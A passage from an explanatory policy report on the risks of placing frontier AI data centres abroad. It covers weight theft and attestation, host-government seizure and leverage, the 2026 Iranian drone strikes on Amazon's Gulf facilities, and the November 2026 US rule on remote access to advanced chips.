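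*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) warns that thieves can also use compression to copy weights much faster, so 93 days is not a guaranteed minimum. The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and cheap to apply, while others thought they would fail and severely hamper legitimate use.

### Encryption while the model runs

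Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and on the way to a data centre. But the chips have to decrypt the weights to calculate with them, so anyone who controls the server can normally read them from its memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The chips set up a protected area that the server's other software cannot read, and encrypt data whenever it leaves that area.

The developer needs to know that the area is genuine before it sends the key to the weights. It can check this from another continent through remote attestation:

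1. The developer encrypts the weights at home and sends them to the foreign site, but keeps the key.
2. The server starts in protected mode, and the chip calculates a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded.
3. The developer sends a new random number. The chip signs the number and the fingerprint with a secret key that it has held since manufacture.
4. The developer uses the manufacturer's records to check the signature, and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software. The random number shows that nobody has replayed an old answer.
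5. If everything matches, the developer sends the key to the weights in a form that only the protected area can open.

If a local administrator changed the software, the fingerprint would be different and the developer would withhold the key, leaving the weights encrypted on the disk. This is valuable at a foreign site because the developer doesn't have to trust everyone who manages the servers. The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly saw confidential computing as the next step in protecting weights, though in mid-2024 it was not yet ready for everyday use.

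It protects against dishonest administrators much better than against a state that owns the building. The owner can remove a server, report it as faulty and examine it for months. Breaking into protected hardware is difficult, but RAND considers it within the abilities of skilled state agencies. An agency that extracted a chip's secret signing key could also fake the answers in step 3 and trick the developer into sending its key to an unprotected machine.

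Chips can also leak information through their power use, timing or radio signals, which someone in the building can measure more easily than someone outside. Attestation shows only which software is running, so approved software with a flaw would still pass the check. It also does not normally prove where the chip is, so location has to be checked separately.

A developer can reduce these risks by employing its own guards, accounting for every server that leaves and withholding decryption keys from any machine that has been out of its sight. All three measures require the host's permission. A developer that cannot get it should probably assume that the host could eventually read the weights if it tried hard enough.

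### Employees who already have access

Two recent criminal cases involved employees of American companies in California. Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for its supercomputing data centres. In March 2024 prosecutors charged him with stealing trade secrets. According to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*, they said he had uploaded more than 500 confidential files while secretly working for two Chinese AI companies, one of which he had founded. He was convicted in January 2026 of what Mint describes as stealing thousands of pages of AI secrets to benefit China.

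The second case is still an allegation. In October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen who worked as an engineer at OpenAI. He is accused of hiding a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. He is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken conversations, according to The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). CNA's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says* reports that the maximum sentence is five years in prison.

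OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken weights. The complaint does not explain what he wanted to do with the recordings, and the published accounts do not connect the Saudi government to the device. He has been a US permanent resident since 2020, so OpenAI would not have needed a licence under the deemed-export rule to share controlled technology with him.

Neither case involved weights, and output limits or confidential computing would probably not have prevented either one. The techniques for building a model can be as valuable as the model, and they take up much less data. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that some techniques can leak through a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. Training models abroad therefore exposes these techniques as well as the weights, because the foreign site would need some engineers who know them. A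 site that only serves a finished model could manage with fewer.

### Which work could go abroad?

RAND does not specify how secure each model needs to be. One reasonable approach is to work out who could steal the weights at each security level, counting the host as a possible thief, and to send abroad only models whose theft the developer could tolerate.

| Level of the foreign site | What the developer should assume | Work that could go there |
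|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Professional criminals could take the weights | Open-weight models |
| SL2 | A criminal syndicate or a dishonest employee could take them | Older closed models that open-weight models have overtaken |
| SL3 | The host could take them if it tried | Released models only slightly ahead of open-weight ones, including further training on local languages |
| SL4 | The host would usually fail, unless it made the theft a top priority | Most current public models |
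| SL5 | Even a top-priority attempt would usually fail | Frontier training, unreleased models and any model with dangerous capabilities |

A thief who has the weights can remove a model's safeguards, so they don't affect its place in this table. A model such as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates as Critical for cyberattacks, therefore belongs in the last row even though the public can use it.

No developer is known to have an SL5 site at home either. Keeping the most dangerous models in the United States makes theft by a foreign host much less likely, but other capable states could still steal them. SL5 may also be incompatible with serving customers, since Thiergart lists as an open question whether inference could continue at all.

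Waiting before sending model weights abroad would make some of these decisions easier. If a developer served a new model only from data centres in its home country for the first six months, the copy it then sent to the Gulf would be worth much less to a thief, because open-weight models soon catch up. Gulf customers could still use the new model during those months, with slightly slower answers.

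Companies largely make these decisions themselves, because the July 2026 rule that opened chip exports to the UAE set no security level for the sites. A cautious developer would rate a Gulf site no higher than SL3 without an independent test. If Microsoft runs OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on its chips in the UAE, SL3 would be adequate for their older models but not for their newest ones.

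## What can a host government or a wartime enemy do to a cluster?

A host state can do serious harm to a developer without stealing its weights. It can take over the data centre, or threaten to interfere with it to get better terms. An enemy of the host can also bomb the site, as Iran did to two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026. There appears to be no public case of a host government seizing a foreign developer's frontier AI cluster, so the evidence on seizure comes mostly from older industries.

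### Court orders and seizure

A takeover could begin with ordinary legal steps. A court in the host state might order the operator to hand over a customer's records and forbid it to tell the customer. A creditor in a commercial dispute might get an order freezing the servers. In an emergency, the government could requisition the whole cluster, send the foreign staff home and put its own engineers in charge. The quieter steps are more likely, because they do the host little harm and outsiders may never hear of them.

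An American operator gives the developer some protection. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Veld and Baker, 2025), a review of 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, points out that the operator's nationality can bring a site under a foreign government's law. If an Emirati court ordered Microsoft to hand over a tenant's files and an American order forbade it, the company would have to break one law or the other. Its executives in the United States would worry more about the American penalty, but its technicians in Abu Dhabi, who can reach the machines, would worry more about the local police. An American operator is therefore less likely to comply quietly, but it can't stop a host that is willing to use force.

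CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* notes that the degree of American control varies by project in the Emirati and Saudi partnerships. G42 is the landlord at the UAE-US AI Campus. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls the company, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times. A tenant could hardly expect G42 to resist a demand from the security services.

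One legal remedy is a "digital embassy", a data centre where the host agrees that another country's law applies. Estonia has kept copies of core government databases in Luxembourg since 2019, and Luxembourg's officials can't enter without Estonian approval, EnterpriseAM reports. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have proposed something similar for foreign governments and firms that store data with them, according to CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil*. Such an agreement would be useful against a local judge or police officer, but much less so against a government that had decided to break it.

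### The obsolescing bargain

A host may get what it wants without seizing anything. Before a foreign company builds a mine or an oilfield, it can choose among countries, so governments offer low taxes and easy permits. Once the company has spent the money, it can't move the mine, so the government can demand better terms. Economists call this the "obsolescing bargain". *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) traces the idea to Raymond Vernon's book *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971).

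Chile's copper industry is the classic case. American companies developed the large mines early in the twentieth century. Chile later raised their taxes and, in the late 1960s, bought majority stakes in the mines. In July 1971 its Congress voted unanimously to nationalise the mines of Anaconda and Kennecott. President Salvador Allende's government then deducted "excess profits" from the compensation, which left nothing for the biggest mines. After the military overthrew Allende, its government agreed to pay the companies but kept the mines.

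A Gulf host would have similar tools. State-backed companies supply the electricity, and the government issues the permits and visas. The full campus would draw so much power that officials could cut its supply during a summer shortage and say, perhaps truthfully, that homes and hospitals had to come first. If they also asked for cheaper computing power for ministries, or for early access to a new model, the developer would have to guess whether the cut was a necessity or a threat.

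But the theory assumes that the foreign company has sunk its own money into the project, and much of the money in Stargate UAE may be the host's. G42 is building the cluster. OpenAI had still not signed a lease there by September 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*, although OpenAI told Reuters it was making "good progress". Without a lease, OpenAI could still withdraw. Microsoft is more exposed because it is putting billions of dollars of its own into the UAE.

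Threatening to seize a data centre may also give a host government less leverage than threatening to seize a mine, because chips lose their value within a few years while a copper deposit keeps its value for decades. A mining company also makes most of its investment once, but a cluster needs new chips every few years to stay near the frontier, and each time its owner can choose to install them in another country. This may be the best reply to the comparison with mining, provided that the host can't buy equally good chips from someone else.

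A cluster also depends on foreign parts, software updates and engineers, which makes it more like a factory than a mine. *Has the obsolescing bargain model obsolesced?*, a student essay, claims that weaker states did much worse when they nationalised foreign factories than when they nationalised mines. That is thin evidence, but the reasoning is plausible. A country can sell copper to almost anyone, while a factory may have to stop production if its foreign supplier cuts it off.

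The UAE also relies on the United States for defence. It has been a US Major Defense Partner since September 2024, a status that only India shares. But Washington wants to keep its bases in the region, so it might hesitate to punish an ally over one company's electricity supply. War on the Rocks, a defence publication, calls American leverage through Gulf data centres "fragile" without resilience and enforceable compliance.

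### How much is a seized cluster worth?

Suppose a host seizes a cluster on the day it opens, and its chips cost $10 billion. In the table, their market value falls by 40% a year as better chips appear. That rate is a guess, so the table also shows a fall of 20% a year. The last column combines the 40% rate with the assumption that a tenth of the working chips fail each year and the host can't replace them.

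| Time after seizure | Falling 20% a year | Falling 40% a year | Falling 40%, with failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the day | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| One year | $8 billion | $6 billion | $5.4 billion |
| Two years | $6.4 billion | $3.6 billion | $2.9 billion |
| Three years | $5.1 billion | $2.2 billion | $1.6 billion |

At the faster rate, a seized cluster loses almost four-fifths of its value in three years. The host would probably also lose access to newer chips during that time. A government that wants a large AI industry would therefore be foolish to seize a cluster for the money. At the 20% rate, the case is less clear because the cluster keeps about half its value. The buildings and power lines would last much longer than the chips, but Nvidia's products account for most of a cluster's cost.

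The chips' market value is the wrong measure of a host's incentives in two situations. In a war or a political crisis, a host might need six months of computing power and not care what the chips would sell for later. A host might also threaten the developer, and the force of a threat depends on what the developer would lose, which can be much more than the host would gain. Cutting the power for two weeks brings the host almost nothing, but it could seriously harm a developer just before a release. Falling chip prices therefore discourage permanent seizure more than they discourage this kind of pressure.

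### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American bases. On 1 March, "objects" struck an Amazon data centre in the UAE and started a fire, and the fire department cut off both the mains power and the generators, according to the Amazon notice in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. The next day, Amazon attributed the damage to drones, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* (2026).

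Drones directly hit two of Amazon's facilities in the UAE, and another landed close enough to a facility in Bahrain to damage it. The attacks damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water from the firefighting did further harm. Chan (2026) points out in *Iran’s revenge* that Amazon's guards, fences and cameras were meant to keep out intruders and were no use against missiles or drones.

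Amazon's service failed because the company had planned for smaller accidents. It divides its cloud into regions, and each region into at least three "availability zones". A zone is one or more data centres, separate from the other zones but within 100 kilometres of them. If a fire or power cut stops one zone, the others take over its work. If each of three zones can handle 100 units of work and customers need 200, the region can lose one zone and still serve everyone. If it loses two, it can handle only half the work.

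The March strikes disabled two of the three UAE zones at once, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. Core computing, storage and database services failed, and the outages affected some banking operations. Amazon told customers to restore their systems from remote backups and to move out of the Middle East. Customers were responsible for making those backups. Bahrain lost one zone in March and a second in April, which took the whole region offline.

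On 15 September Amazon announced that it could not restore data and resources that customers had kept only in its Bahrain region, or only in one of the UAE zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). It was still working on the other two UAE zones, both of which it now listed as affected. Most customers had already moved. Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026) quotes Amazon as writing that the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". Amazon promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

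Iran's Revolutionary Guard announced on 21 July that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain, but nobody could independently verify the claim (Altawell 2026, *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*). Kommersant's *КСИР заявил об уничтожении дата-центра Amazon в Бахрейне* reports that the Guard later claimed again to have destroyed an Amazon data centre there. Amazon's Bahrain cloud region had been offline since April, so the outage is not evidence for or against either claim.

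The Guard says it attacked Amazon's site in Bahrain because the site helped provide intelligence to the American military. Whether or not this is true, it shows that a civilian tenant can suffer because an enemy believes the same building serves a military customer.

### Iran's threat to Stargate UAE

On 3 April 2026 an Iranian officer, Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari, threatened Stargate UAE by name in a video. According to The Next Web (2026), he said Iran would strike if the United States carried out threatened attacks on Iranian civilian infrastructure. Days earlier the Revolutionary Guard had named 18 American technology companies as legitimate military targets.

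w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* quotes the video as threatening "complete and utter annihilation" of energy and technology sites in the region that have American shareholders. The video then showed satellite images of the construction site. The site's location had not been public, but two people familiar with the matter later confirmed to Reuters that it is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has targeted during the war.

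No strike on Stargate UAE appears to have been reported, but Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026) argues that Iran's threat to the site was more than rhetoric, because Iran had already hit commercial data centres. Iran also claimed in early April to have attacked an Oracle data centre in Dubai. The Dubai authorities called this "fake news", but a day later said they had responded to an incident.

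Ceasefires have given little security. A truce was in place by 9 April, and in June the two sides signed a memorandum meant to lead to a lasting peace, but they were exchanging strikes again in July. A developer that began a three-month training run in the Gulf after the June signing would have been partway through when the fighting resumed.

### Disperse, defend or bury

Six people familiar with the project told Reuters in September that the UAE was revising the plans for its 5 GW campus because of the war. Four of the six expected a network of data centres across the country instead of the single 26-square-kilometre site in the original design. The first phase would go ahead at its present site with some added protection.

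Officials were also considering drone and missile interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, and backup power and cooling. Some halls might go underground, and those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, might go inside mountains in the north and northeast. Reuters could not establish how close officials were to a final plan, or how it would affect the cost and timetable. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that the details were "subject to continuous review". G42's reply and the sources' account can both be true, since a company can keep building the first phase while officials redesign the rest.

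Dispersal limits the damage from one hit. If the UAE divided 5 GW into 25 sites of 200 MW, destroying one would remove 4% of the capacity. But air defences would have 25 places to protect, and the sites could still share a power station or a cable. Drone strikes on two Saudi oil-processing plants in 2019 disrupted nearly half of the kingdom's production, according to CSIS. In 2024, cuts to four cables in the Red Sea disrupted about a quarter of internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East. Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the UAE government's head of cyber security, accepts that protection must extend to substations, cable routes and subsea links, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026).

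Burying the data halls protects the chips better than it protects the site's ability to operate. Almost all the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat, which has to be released above ground, so parts of the cooling system would remain exposed, along with the power lines. An attacker who destroyed them could shut the site down, though the owner would still have the chips and the stored data.

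Security consultants told Forbes that advanced security can take up to 5% of construction costs, EnterpriseAM reports. That would be up to $1.5 billion on a $30 billion project, and tunnels would presumably cost more. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute sees no reason for the war to stop construction, since Ukraine has kept building computing infrastructure under fire. Ukraine shows that data centres can run during a war, but it is a weak guide for developers because they can choose where to build and Ukraine cannot.

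### Training runs and public services

| Danger | For a training run | For a service that users rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover by the host | The run stops, and the host may hold the latest saved copy | Local users lose the service or depend on the host for it; others can move |
| Threats over power, permits or access | A short interruption can delay a release at a bad moment | Higher costs, or demands about customers and content |
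| Attack | The developer loses all work since the last copy it stored elsewhere, and perhaps the cluster | An outage until users move to another site, and permanent loss of data kept only locally |

A training run is harder to move than a service. Suppose a missile destroys the cluster on day 60 of a 90-day run. If the developer stored a complete copy of the run's state in another country on day 56, it loses four days of work and needs another 34 days on a cluster of the same size. If all its copies were on the site, it needs the full 90 days again. In both cases, a spare cluster of that size may not exist.

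Protection against theft makes this problem worse. A limit on outgoing data that would delay a thief by 93 days would delay a full backup by just as long, and the copy would arrive after the run was due to finish. The developer would have to open a faster connection at set times or send encrypted drives out under guard, and each transfer would give a thief another opportunity. A site at risk of both bombing and espionage is therefore a particularly bad place for frontier training.

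Inference is much easier to move. AGSI, a think tank that studies the Gulf states, calls it "migratory and price sensitive". The developer already has copies of the weights elsewhere, so it can send users' requests to another country if it has spare machines there. A company with 10% of its capacity in the Gulf and 15% idle elsewhere could lose every Gulf site and still serve everyone, though some users would get slower answers. If it had 30% in the Gulf and the same spare capacity elsewhere, it would have to turn some users away.

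Local customers are worse off than the developer. A bank that must keep its records in the country can't send them abroad at short notice. Jesse Marks of Rihla Research & Advisory similarly argues that a global cloud company can shift its work to another country, but a ministry that runs its own single data centre may have nowhere to move its work if the building is damaged.

### Would another country be safer?

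Ten months before the first strike, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, fellows at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, warned against depending on the Gulf. In *Don’t Offshore American AI to the Middle East* (2025), they argue that companies could find abundant energy in Australia, Canada, Finland and Norway, which they consider far more reliable. They would let American companies build some data centres in the Gulf, but not their largest and most sophisticated. Their case was mainly about political dependence and links with China, and the war has strengthened it.

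The obsolescing bargain applies in allied countries too. Norway imposed a special tax on oil companies in 1975, after they had begun to invest in its waters. But the tax was an ordinary law, and the companies stayed. In a country with independent courts and a long record of protecting foreign property, the likely danger is a higher tax or a delayed permit, and seizure is very unlikely.

The risk of attack varies more among the allies. Australia and Canada are far from any current war. Finland and Norway border Russia, so they are within easy range of its missiles, but both belong to NATO, and an attack on either could start a war with the whole alliance. The UAE had no comparable commitment from allies when Iran struck it.

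A site in the United States is well beyond the range of the drones that hit Amazon's buildings, though saboteurs could still attack its power supply. A developer that builds at home can still face government pressure, as Anthropic did in 2026. Moving the machines abroad would not have helped, because American law applies to the company and the chips wherever they are. A foreign site adds a second government that can interfere, so a developer needs a strong reason to use one, such as electricity that it can't get at home for years.

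## How can the US control who uses its chips abroad?

American export law applies to American chips wherever they are, but until November 2026 it controlled who could own them much better than who could use them. A new rule is meant to close this gap by requiring the companies that sell and run the chips to identify their customers. Those companies can miss things or prefer not to look, so some legislators and researchers also want technical ways to check where a chip is and what it is computing.

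### Renting instead of buying

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring a licence for advanced chips going to any country if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). A Chinese company therefore could not order 1,000 chips for an office in Malaysia without a licence, but it could apparently rent that many from a Malaysian company that had bought them lawfully, send its data and code over the internet, and download the trained model. BIS had long advised that a business renting out computing capacity was not exporting anything to its customers.

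Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were soon regularly among the ten largest importers of advanced American AI chips. Some of those chips served local customers or American cloud companies, and smugglers probably moved others into China. The import figures therefore do not show how much computing power Chinese companies rented.

According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS warned in May 2025 that supplying chips to a data centre that trained models for Chinese companies was a "red flag", a sign of possible use for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Suppliers had to investigate any red flag they saw, but a Chinese company with a harmless explanation could still rent the chips.

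Renting out chips leaves the United States with more control than selling them to China would, because a data centre can end a contract and chips sold to China are hard to recover. However, the customer keeps any model it has already trained.

### What the November rule covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) interim final rule on remote access to GPUs took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which also directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale reads this unusual statement as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

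Its main provision is a new section of the export regulations, 744.24. Anyone who sends advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre needs a licence if they know the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to restricted-country companies. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the total processing performance (TPP) of all the chips those companies can use. BIS reviews applications case by case and allows no licence exceptions.

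Under the new US restrictions on AI chip sales, the location of a data centre hardly matters. A site in Norway needs the same licence as one in Malaysia if its customer is headquartered in Beijing. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) incorrectly describes the restrictions as applying to data centres in countries under a US arms embargo.

The customer's ultimate parent counts too, so a Chinese company can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) puts the number of embargoed countries at 22, while Katten lists 24. The difference probably matters little in practice, since China is the only embargoed country with a large AI industry.

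The licence requirement also covers computing power that someone else uses on a restricted-country company's behalf. Holland & Knight point to a passage in the rule's introduction about customers that train models for such companies or provide models to them. Suppose a French firm rents 2,000 chips in Norway, trains a translation model and licenses it to a phone maker in Shenzhen. The chip supplier would need a licence if it had reason to know about the arrangement. Read literally, the passage might also apply to a developer that sells the same model to everyone and has a few Chinese business customers. BIS was presumably thinking of models built to order, but the wording doesn't make this clear.

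Counting networked sites as one is meant to stop a data-centre owner from dividing a large cluster into several small ones on paper.

Surprisingly, the rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have not left the country. A Chinese company barred from renting 2,000 chips in Malaysia could try to rent them in Virginia without triggering this rule. However, American authorities can inspect a site and demand its records much more easily in Virginia than in Malaysia.

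The other exclusion is for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social network shows each user. The data centre must use the computing power only for this purpose, and the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. Katten warns that operators may not be able to rely on this exclusion because, according to the rule's introduction, those serving such systems will need a licence after 90 days.

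### How much is 12 million TPP?

TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high, which applies when the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zero, but TPP uses the lower, "dense" figure.

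A data centre can offer restricted-country companies up to 757 H100s without passing the limit (12 million ÷ 15,832 = 757.96). The chip values in the table come from the National Law Review, which treats them as rough estimates.

| Nvidia chip | Operations a second (trillions) × bits | TPP | Chips needed to pass the limit | TPP of 100,000 chips, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 | 758 | 132 |
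| B200 | 4,500 × 8 | 36,000 | 334 | 300 |
| B300 | 13,500 × 4 | 54,000 | 223 | 450 |

Nvidia sells the B300 in racks of 72, and four racks are enough to exceed the limit. But the B300 gets its high score from 4-bit operations, while much of training needs 8 bits or more. At 8 bits the B300 is about as fast as the B200, so the limit restricts training on B300s more than the number of chips suggests.

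The rule's limit of 757 H100s is less than 1% of a 100,000-chip cluster, which was among the largest in the world in 2024, and is far too little to train a frontier model from scratch. But 757 H100s could repeat the final training run of V3, a model the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in December 2024, in about five months. DeepSeek reported that the run took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s but have slower connections. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, and V3 is now well behind the frontier. A company could also use 757 chips to adapt a newer open-weight model or serve one to many users.

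WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy chips totalling up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the threshold. But that rule counted chips shipped to a buyer, while the threshold counts chips a customer can use remotely.

It is also unclear whether a data centre must add up the computing power it rents to all its Chinese customers. If two unrelated companies rent 400 H100s each, neither passes the limit alone, but their combined total of about 12.7 million TPP does. WilmerHale describes the total as the access that companies covered by the rule receive, which suggests adding them together. Katten advises data centres to track the total for each group of related customers. A cautious operator would track both totals until BIS clarifies which one counts.

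### The older rule and its 50% test

BIS also said that the 2023 rule already covered some rentals. In its view, chips are "for" a restricted-country company if that company buys them or uses more than half of a data centre's total computing power. This interpretation and the new limit are two separate tests.

| H100s in the foreign data centre | Rented to a Chinese company | Share of the total | Aggregate TPP rented | Which test it fails |
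|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 500 | 5% | 7.9 million | Neither |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% | 31.7 million | The new limit |
| 500 | 400 | 80% | 6.3 million | The older rule, as BIS reads it |
| 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 14.2 million | Both |

Under BIS's reading of the older rule, a supplier could have broken the law in 2024 by equipping a small data centre in Malaysia mainly for a Chinese tenant. BIS tells companies in this position to submit a voluntary self-disclosure. Katten recommends speaking to a lawyer first.

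The words "for an entity" can be read this way. But many suppliers would have had little warning of it, because BIS had advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export. In its May 2025 warning, BIS treated training for Chinese companies as a reason for suspicion and did not mention a 50% test, which also weakens its position. As recently as May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said its guidance did not require genuine data-centre operators to stop using chips they already had. A company facing a penalty for conduct before November 2026 would have a decent argument that it could not have known the rule.

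### Who has to check the customer?

A chip supplier must ask the foreign data centre how it checks its own customers, and must be able to show BIS the answer. The checks have to establish whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls a customer, directly or indirectly. If the data centre won't or can't provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

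This presumption is probably the most important part of the rule in practice. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" already includes awareness of a high probability. BIS would ordinarily have to find evidence of that awareness, but under the presumption, a supplier that asks no questions is worse off than one that asks and gets a plausible answer.

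Export-control duties continue after delivery. If a data centre first rents its chips to an Indonesian bank and later to a large Chinese developer, BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer, and the data-centre operator needs a licence even if it never imported anything. A supplier that ships chips without a licence must tell the recipient about this.

Checks on remote users have some precedent. When BIS relaxed its policy on selling certain chips to China in January 2026, the conditions in the Federal Register (2026) required the buyer to carry out rigorous checks to keep out unauthorised remote users. An independent laboratory also had to examine every shipment before it left the United States. A laboratory can confirm what a chip is, but finding unauthorised users still depends on a Chinese buyer checking its own customers.

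For the rule to work, a data centre operator has to investigate its own paying customers. It can check company registers, ask who the real owners are and require customers not to resell. Katten suggests contracts that let the operator audit a customer and suspend its service. The operator also sees how many chips a customer uses, when it uses them and where the payments come from, which a supplier in California would struggle to learn. The operator has a commercial reason to accept a weak explanation, but fear of losing its supply of chips gives it a reason to refuse.

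### How could a customer hide?

A developer in Shenzhen that wanted 2,000 H100s could rent them through its own Singapore subsidiary, but a search of company records should find the parent. Instead, a friend in Singapore could set up a company, with the developer funding it through a private loan and telling the friend's engineers what to train. The register would then list a Singaporean owner and no Chinese parent. To uncover the arrangement, the data centre's operator would have to ask why a new company with few employees could afford so much computing power.

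The developer could also split its order without using false names. It could rent 667 chips from each of three large, unconnected data centres, or about 10.6 million TPP at each. Every site would stay below the limit, and no operator would know about the other two orders. This works well for serving users, because each request needs only one site, but badly for training, because the three groups of chips would have to exchange results constantly. Connecting them to do so would probably make them linked data centres. The rule therefore restricts training large models more than running them.

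Resellers make it harder to detect who is using the chips. A data centre may rent 5,000 chips to a company that rents them out again by the hour, often to other resellers. The rule covers indirect access, but each extra company in the chain may have missing or false records.

The best-known allegations concern Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that has bought large numbers of Nvidia chips for data centres in Southeast Asia. Johnson cites reports that Alice Huang of Megaspeed helped broker deals with Nvidia worth $12 billion, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. American policymakers are examining whether she is a Chinese government asset. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, resigned as chief executive days before the rule came out, after reports of a relationship with her and other matters.

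None of this is a legal finding, and no criminal charge against Megaspeed appears to be public. Singapore's police confirmed in October 2025 that they were investigating the company, which said it followed the law. Nvidia said at the time that its own inquiry had found no reason to believe anyone had diverted its products. The Vanguard USA (2026) relays a TechCrunch report that the US government has wanted to put Megaspeed on a restricted list.

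The press sometimes conflates two accusations against companies like Megaspeed. Secretly shipping chips into China without a licence breaks American export rules. Keeping them in Malaysia and renting them to Chinese customers might have been lawful before November, depending on whether BIS is right about the 50% test. Megaspeed's ownership also matters. Johnson calls the company Chinese, and if its ultimate parent were in China, suppliers would have needed a licence for every advanced chip they sold it, whoever used the chips afterwards.

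### The 90-day deadline and the five countries

Data centres that were already providing more than the limit to restricted-country companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition these licences would lift, which makes it hard to say what offence an operator would commit by continuing without one. But an operator that ignores the deadline may be unable to buy more American chips.

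The US also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. Suppliers that use the exemption for recipients with a US headquarters or parent must report to BIS every month. According to the National Law Review (2026), each report must identify the companies involved and their ultimate parents, as well as the product, quantity, TPP and final destination. These reports could give BIS a fairly good record of where the largest American cloud companies put their chips in the five countries, though not of who rents them.

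The commerce secretary can add countries to the five after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The Commerce Department has also threatened to impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia is already responding to such pressure. Its trade minister announced in November that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports.

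BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which also ended the programme that would have let data centres with good security receive more chips. The new rule does not replace that programme. A data centre with no customers from restricted countries can have very poor security without breaking section 744.24.

### Did BIS have the power to do this?

BIS issued the rule under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it control exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of goods, software and technology. Renting out a chip that stays in the same rack does not look much like any of these. BIS also seemed to doubt that the 2018 law covered such rentals, because it had asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act.

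Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* reports that the House of Representatives passed that bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026. It had not become law when BIS issued the rule. If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

BIS can reply that most of section 744.24 needs no new power, because the section requires a licence for sending hardware to a place where it will be used in a particular way, and export rules have long restricted goods according to their use. This is a good answer when Nvidia ships new chips to a data centre that plans to rent them to a Chinese developer, but it is less convincing when a Malaysian operator bought its chips lawfully three years ago and has now signed a new customer. The regulations define a change of use within a foreign country as a transfer,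 but a court might doubt that Congress meant that definition to cover a customer logging in from abroad.

A foreign operator that wanted to contest the rule's legality would face the 2018 act's limits on court challenges, and suing the bureau that approves its chip orders is risky. So the rule may influence behaviour for years before any court decides whether all of it is lawful.

### Can a chip prove where it is?

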